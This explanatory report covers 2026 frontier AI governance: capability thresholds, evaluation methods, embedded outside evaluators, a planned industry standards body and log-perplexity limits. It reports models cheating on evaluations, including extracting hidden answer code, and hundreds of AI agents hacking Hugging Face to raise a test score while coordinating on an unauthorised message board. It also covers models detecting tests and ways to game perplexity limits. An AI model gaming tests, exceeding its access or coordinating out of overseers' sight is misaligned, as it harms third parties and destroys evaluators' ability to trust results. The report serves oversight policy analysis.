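Anterola and colleagues measure automated AI research by the speed of progress, because it has no single victim or method of attack. They started from Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. Anthropic's, as of April 2026, was progress at twice the normal rate, which they assume lasts a year. That would be 24 months of progress in 12, a gain of 12 months. OpenAI's 2025 threshold was five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, that is 15 months of progress in 3, also a gain of 12 months.

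They chose OpenAI's version as the common minimum because a model would have to be more capable to reach it than to reach the others. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to include it. A model would cross the threshold if it caused progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

To measure progress, they suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones, so the index should remain useful for longer than a single test. A company's rate of progress is

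(new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between their releases.

They tried this on Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That 16-point gain is a rate of about 43.6 points a year. They took the normal rate from the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic also gained 16 points, or about 16.4 points a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.66, well short of the trigger of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it.

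The test is simple, and any outsider with the scores can repeat it. But Anthropic chose its own benchmarks for the index, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. A common threshold would need an outside body to calculate the scores for every company. The normal rate also came from only two models, although the method calls for a trend line through more.

A bigger problem is that the trigger misses slower accelerations, however long they last. A company that progressed at twice the normal rate for a year would meet Anthropic's threshold but not the common one. Even a company that progressed at four times the normal rate for two years would not meet the common threshold, though it would have made six extra years of progress. The two laboratories' thresholds are equal only in the total gain, so it would make more sense to measure that directly and act when it reaches 12 months.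 Mythos Preview had gained about seven months by this measure.

Anterola and colleagues also point out that a jump in the score reflects how quickly earlier models and researchers worked, and the new model may speed things up further before anyone measures the effect. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. The score can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers. They suggest that fast progress may justify more safeguards whatever the cause, because it leaves society less time to prepare for every other danger.

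### Three results for one model

Anterola and colleagues considered another measure of progress, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete half of the time. They thought METR's tests were nearly exhausted. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

METR's next evaluation revealed another difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

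| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a common threshold were set at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons (for tasks that models complete 80% of the time) had been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, the difference due to the counting rule equals about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

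Cheating affects the cyber trigger too. The Decoder reports that AISI found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of cyber test runs, depending on the model. A single completed attack triggers the proposed floor, so one undetected case of cheating could trigger it.

Counting every cheat as a failure risks understating what a model can do. A model that breaks into the software scoring its test has failed the task, but it has also shown that it can hack. The router mistake in Zero Energy is a borderline case, because real networks contain mistakes too. For a cyber threshold, having a person review such runs would be safer than discarding them or automatically marking them as failures. The companies should choose a rule before the test, when nobody knows which model it will favour.

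METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

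## Outside evaluators and an industry standards body, July to October 2026

Anterola and colleagues based their calculation on test results that others had published. Outsiders can learn little from such results about what goes on inside a company, where developers train and use models long before releasing them.

The week before the paper came out, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. No one had told them to. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

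OpenAI let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring software functioned, rather than to steal the answers.

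A test score wouldn't have revealed any of this. But METR saw only one incident, after it happened, because OpenAI allowed it to. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, an outside evaluator invited to study one incident would have missed most of them.

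### Three plans for a regulator

Before the public knew about the break-in, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares each plan with the existing body it resembles.

| | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing body | FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers | The Federal Aviation Administration | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
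| Who would run it | A standards body that the industry funds and the US government oversees | A federal agency | An international forum led by the United States |
| What it would do | Test models about 30 days before release, voluntarily at first | Require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research | Certify countries, companies and safety standards |
| How it could enforce its rules | Testing could later become a condition of release in the US | Block a release, from the agency's first day | Withhold access to frontier models and markets |

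In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In four years, models had gone from barely writing coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thought rules even stricter than mandatory testing might become necessary, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Hassabis published his plan for a standards body on 14 July. Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that the leading companies would pay for the body, but its board would include independent technical experts and members of the open-source community. The body would write its own tests, including the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier". Those benchmarks would be a shared capability threshold, but reaching it would only subject a model to testing. The body would still have to decide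 which test results should prevent a release.

This plan won the widest support, perhaps because it required the least at the start. Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, also saw merit in it. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA.

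FINRA's record is a warning, though. One of its former heads of enforcement said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label a firm "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. (SLCG advises law firms that specialise in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral.) In the invented two-company game described earlier, a fine worth less than 2 points wouldn't deter a company even if inspectors caught every breach.

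Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a clear plan for making the tests mandatory.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, worry about who pays for safety standards and testing. Credit-rating agencies charge the companies whose debt they rate, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that the people who define "safe" take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, which anyone could use to get comparable results. Public-interest institutions would do the testing, for example RAND for its national security expertise together with the Center for Democracy & Technology for its knowledge of civil rights.

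That division would suit a common floor well. The companies would not make the value judgement about how much risk to accept, but they would still supply the expertise and equipment that only they have in quantity.

### The employees' statement and Amodei's essay

Also in July, employees of the companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. They warned that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

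The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but didn't say when anyone should use it, which probably made the statement easier to sign. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved.

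Altman moved in the same direction after the Hugging Face break-in, which he said had forced OpenAI to pause its training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on a podcast that Axios quotes.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, days after one of Anthropic's researchers had resigned with a public warning. He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent access.
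2. They agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked AI progress", with help from the US and other democratic governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause because it couldn't count on its competitors. The second step is an attempt to get the coordination it had found missing.

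Amodei divided the third step into four levels of difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Countries could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on systems that improve themselves would be harder still. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

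He also accepted that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). With a nine-month lead, for example, American companies could give up at most nine months in total before a Chinese project overtook them, and they would have less room if the lead shrank.

Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed the essay's direction. Altman said that "pacing" didn't mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that coordination was needed, because he thought companies already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

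### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step was to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so they could watch a company's safety practices day to day. This didn't require anyone else's agreement, and he committed Anthropic to it immediately. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

The terms took longer to settle. Reuters reported, in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

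METR obtained much of this from Anthropic, which announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can't see customer data, privileged legal material or details of model architecture.

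Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden information. METR is the only evaluator at the top of Anthropic's three levels, and the others have weaker rights. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission.

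OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows the appointments the two companies had announced by December 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, is the source for several of the limits on OpenAI's evaluators.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (non-profit) | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
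| Anthropic | SecureBio (non-profit) | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Test models' abilities and whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with limited access and publication rights |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; can talk only to approved staff |
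| OpenAI | METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

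Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which had good reason to want better oversight. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. This project would be much more relevant to thresholds than the first.

### What the evaluators may tell the public

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right matters because Apollo may have to leave out evidence.

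If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the employee said. OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

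Critics said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

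thezvi reports a more serious complaint. Three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, and whom OpenAI later fired, said that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. OpenAI's stated reason for firing them apparently concerned improper sharing of information during a collaboration with outsiders. The facts of their cases are in dispute, but current employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even one they have permission to talk to.

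Legal investigations could have a similar effect, since a company might show its evaluators less if the government can later question them about it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was investigating how AI companies contain their agents and disclose incidents. It planned to compel testimony from METR as well as from company executives, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

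It's less clear who pays the evaluators. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* takes this to mean that Anthropic can't fund them. A research group that studies unreleased models also depends on the companies for continued access, because each company decides whom to invite back.

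For thresholds, the two programmes differ most in scope. METR can look at Anthropic's practices as a whole, so it could check whether a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds. It might also find out whether AI or extra computing power caused a jump in progress, which the proposed speed test can't show. Anthropic says it can't publish some information, such as information about computing power and training, but it offers evaluators "deep access" to it.

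METR will examine one training run at OpenAI. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. So although METR works inside both companies, it can't yet compare how strictly they apply their thresholds.

### How this differs from government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had mostly tested models from outside the companies, measuring what a model could do, usually shortly before or after its release. An evaluator inside the company can also see how staff respond to a worrying result and study models used only internally. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so tests just before a public release would have come too late.

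Anthropic compares its programme with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But those inspectors work for the regulator, and a bank can't choose them or decide what they may publish.

Government testing of AI also depends on the companies' goodwill. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies decide whether to give outside testers access, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls this a first for a major model. A parliamentary committee recommended giving the institute a basis in law.

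The Trump administration replaced its original choice to direct CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Kahn). But government testers, unlike evaluators inside companies, can use classified intelligence about likely attackers and don't need the company's money. The two kinds of testing would work best together, but as of autumn 2026 a company could refuse either.

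Competitors might also test each other's models, as Musk suggested. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's commercially available models without keeping each other's data. A rival has the skill to find a dangerous flaw and a strong incentive to report it, but under these terms it would have only a paying customer's access, and only after the model had gone on sale.

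### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

If evaluators at different companies use different methods, nobody can compare their findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to address this through a shared standards body. Their working group had met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a body based on Hassabis's idea.

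Almost everything else comes from anonymous sources quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The plan could have changed since.

李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a detailed Chinese summary of the report. The authority would have four main functions:

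- It would support testing by third parties before a model's release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.
- It would certify auditors.

The third could matter most for thresholds, because the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own. An authority that explained what those commitments require could give companies a shared baseline year or definition of "severe". It could also offer only general guidance, as the Frontier Model Forum has. Certifying auditors would help with measurement, because auditors required to use the same methods should reach similar conclusions about the same model.

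The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add to them, but the group hadn't settled how to divide the work.

The authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. The group didn't expect the first round to include Meta or the many developers of open models, although the standards could cover their models later if those models reached the required level of capability. This would leave a large gap at first, since at least one model intended for open release, Kimi K3, had already completed AISI's simulated network attack.

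Names under discussion for chief executive, chair and other posts included the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg, and two former White House technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan (Trump) and Arati Prabhakar (Biden). For scientific adviser, the group had considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano. The group hadn't yet contacted some of these people.

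Barnes and Christiano would be natural choices, since Christiano and METR, under its earlier name, helped shape Anthropic's first thresholds. Both would also have conflicts of interest to manage. METR, which Barnes heads, evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI and might need certification from an authority that Barnes had advised. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI.

The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes research and guidance. The authority's planners want a body that can put standards into practice and perhaps test models. It isn't clear whether the Forum's other members would join it. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating one.

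*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the authority's powers to punish a company remained undefined. The companies had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

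### Does civil society get a vote?

None of the reported plans gives civil society groups a seat or a vote in the authority, and the group hadn't settled the rules for membership. Hassabis's July proposal had places for independent experts and open-source developers, who might have no connection to the groups that campaign for the public. A scientific adviser from METR would bring civil society's expertise into the authority without giving civil society groups any control over decisions.

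Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for public-interest organisations and for allied governments. They also propose that a small coalition, including a civil society organisation, work with the companies and the government on the first design. A group that joins after the companies have written the rules can usually only suggest amendments, as many participants in the European code found.

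FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, but this may not prevent industry control. Suppose a board has eight public members and seven from industry. If one public member starts to consult for an AI company, the industry has eight sympathetic votes out of fifteen, although the official count hasn't changed. Nguyen and colleagues call this "composition drift". Strict rules on conflicts of interest would help, as would a requirement that a majority of the public members approve any threshold.

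### What rivals may lawfully agree

US competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are most hostile to those that fix prices or limit what companies sell. A joint pause would deliberately limit what companies sell. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent it.

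Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

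The legal risk probably depends on what the companies do together:

| Conduct | Likely risk |
|---|---|
| One company withholds its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share test methods and reports of safety incidents | Low, if they don't also exchange prices, release dates or product plans |
| Companies adopt a common floor that requires certain safeguards | Moderate. It resembles an ordinary safety standard, but could keep some products off the market |
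| Companies refuse to supply or work with anyone who doesn't join | High, because it can shut out competitors |
| Companies agree how fast to improve their models or when to release them | High, because it directly limits competition |

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from competition law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Fladgate).

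Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before acting on safety. He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Amodei wanted the companies to agree on both safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and the limits on speed are more likely to need a waiver. Most of the functions reported for the Standards Authority are in the table's second and third rows, where companies can do a lot under existing law.

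A common floor would be safer legally if it were open to every developer, if the reasons for it were published, and if a company could meet it in more than one way. It would be safer still if a government set it, because the companies would then be obeying a rule instead of agreeing with one another. The White House left the companies with more of the legal risk by having them reach a consensus first.

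### Would shared rules entrench the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected that a handful of companies from one country would write them "behind an antitrust waiver".

Part of the concern is cost. In an invented example, tests, audits and extra staff cost every developer $30 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion and 30% for one that takes in $100 million. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

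The FRONTIER Act would exempt small companies from the heavier duties, but this is only a partial solution, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. A threshold based on capability is better, since a start-up whose models stay below it would pay nothing. A start-up that crosses it would have to pay, which would be hard to call unfair if its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

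Gomez has an interest in the outcome too. Cohere's framework came last in SaferAI's assessment, so Cohere would probably have to change more than Anthropic to meet a common floor. But his point about who writes the rules doesn't depend on his motives. The largest companies might choose tests that suit their models, or safeguards that only a closed model can have, such as monitoring its users. The plan for the Standards Authority seems particularly awkward for Meta and the open-model developers, who would escape its first assessments but could later have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

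The charge of entrenchment is a good argument against letting three companies control the standards, but a weaker argument against having standards. Dividing money and seats as Nguyen and colleagues suggest would address most of that concern.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The text is 308 words long, according to AI Central, and has four parts. Each company should:

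- monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment;
- give an internal team the power to verify its safety controls;
- submit to an independent external auditor;
- have a committee of its board oversee all this.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no deadlines, names no auditors, and has no penalty for companies that ignore it. AI Central argues that all the leading developers already do what the accord calls for in some form, and that they had spent September asking for stricter rules. The second claim was true of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Zuckerberg and Huang had argued against new rules, so the accord may have been close to the most that all six companies would sign.

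Its main achievement was the range of companies it brought together. Meta had refused to sign the European code and wasn't part of the working group on the Standards Authority, but here it accepted the principle of an outside auditor. The companies also acknowledged that the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". AI Central sees this as a way for the largest companies to write future law. It could equally help a legislator who wants to make outside audits compulsory, since the companies have already agreed to them in public.

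The accord doesn't set a level of capability or risk at which a company must act, so auditors have no common threshold to check. OpenAI presents its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, but thezvi interprets them as not checking OpenAI's own thresholds either.

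## Proposals for shared limits, November 2026

In November 2026, a group of countries, companies and civil society organisations promised in Paris to develop common standards for testing. Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that could give auditors a common threshold to check.

### What log-perplexity measures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that companies compare how well their models predict text. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. Developers then use other methods, such as reinforcement learning, to draw out abilities the model already has.

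Perplexity is the usual measure of this. Testers give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, gives the formula for *n* tokens:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

Log-perplexity is the logarithm of that number. If a model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three correct tokens, their product would be 0.1 and the log-perplexity would be −ln(0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.77. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

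| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | OpenAI's recent models | Transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | One he doesn't name | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, which he can't predict |

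If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%. At a loss of 0.69, in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, the probability would be 50%. OpenAI measured this on its internal code, so the numbers would be different for novels or news articles.

The mathematical results strongly impressed Pachocki. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and when it moved to the model at 0.76, solutions began arriving one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

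His range of 0.68 to 0.7 is still a guess based on a few earlier models. Pachocki says it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

### A limit without a number

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate these future models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone uses one, whether inside the company or in a public release.

He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, after which they could continue to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to get less reliable, partly because models are getting better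 at noticing when someone is testing them.

As Mint pointed out, he doesn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. He expects new abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't propose that range as the limit. He also doesn't promise that OpenAI will stop at any score if its rivals don't.

This is an if-then commitment like those in the companies' safety frameworks, but it would apply even if nobody had thought to test for the next dangerous ability. Developers can also measure log-perplexity during pre-training, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after building it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

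It would also reflect much of the progress that comes from better algorithms, which is an advantage over training compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

A fixed limit would also let people act without first working out whether AI or extra computers caused an acceleration, which the rate-of-progress test described earlier can't show. Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

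### Equal models, unequal scores

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 0.2 per byte (a byte is roughly one letter of English). The first model's tokens average 4 bytes each and the second's average 3.2. Their log-perplexities per token are

4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and 3.2 × 0.2 = 0.64.

If the limit were 0.68 per token, only the second model would appear to have crossed it. But both models would have the same total loss of 2,000 on a 10,000-byte file, which the second splits into 3,125 tokens and the first into 2,500.

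In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for this difference wasn't hard. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company that wants a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

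The employees are right that the arithmetic is easy. Dividing each score by the average number of bytes per token gives 0.2 for both models in the example. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte, which is the same measure in different units (0.2 becomes about 0.29 bits).

A per-byte score would also stop a company from escaping the limit by switching to longer tokens. But someone would have to convert the limit too. If 0.68 referred to the first model's tokens, it would become 0.17 per byte, and neither model would have crossed it. If it referred to the second model's tokens, it would become 0.2125, and both models would have crossed it. So the companies would have to renegotiate the limit from the start.

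Differences in tokens may distort even OpenAI's own chart. thezvi reports some concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how it divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, which tends to make tokens longer and per-token scores worse, so the chart could understate progress around then. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, also worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

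### What a per-byte score would leave open

All the companies would have to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's test text is private company code, which rivals can't normally see. If OpenAI published it, copies would probably end up in training data, and models trained on it would score better without being more capable. If OpenAI kept it secret, nobody else could check the results.

An independent body could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it. It could add newly written material each year, and compare an older model's scores before and after each addition to correct for any change in difficulty. The testers would need to see the probabilities that each base model, the version before the later stages of training, assigns to the text. Companies often don't release that version, so the testers would need access of the kind METR has at Anthropic.

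Scores also depend on the choice of text. The models of a company that specialises in programming might score well on code and badly on biology papers, although biology could be the greater danger. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, but he reported scores on code because OpenAI relies on those most.

A limit based on perplexity would give companies a reason to want a worse score. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman said it must be easy to make perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities that a company cares about. For example, a developer could make its model guess at random 5% of the time during the test. The correct token would get about 95% of its former probability, which adds −ln(0.95), or roughly 0.05, to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.66 would then score 0.71, and the developer could remove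 the guessing afterwards.

An evaluator who could inspect the model would probably catch such a crude trick. A company that had quietly left out training data resembling the test would be harder to spot. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate.

Log-perplexity also misses most of what developers do after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without improving their score. On thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

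### Does a better score mean a more dangerous model?

Even an accurate score is of little use for judging any particular danger. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, welcomes the data but objects that log-perplexity can't show what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software. He would rather test, in an isolated environment, whether models complete dangerous tasks or exceed their permissions. Those tests measure behavior more directly related to the harm, but as AISI found with its hardened network, they can become obsolete as soon as testers use them. A company could sensibly use log-perplexity to decide when to run them.

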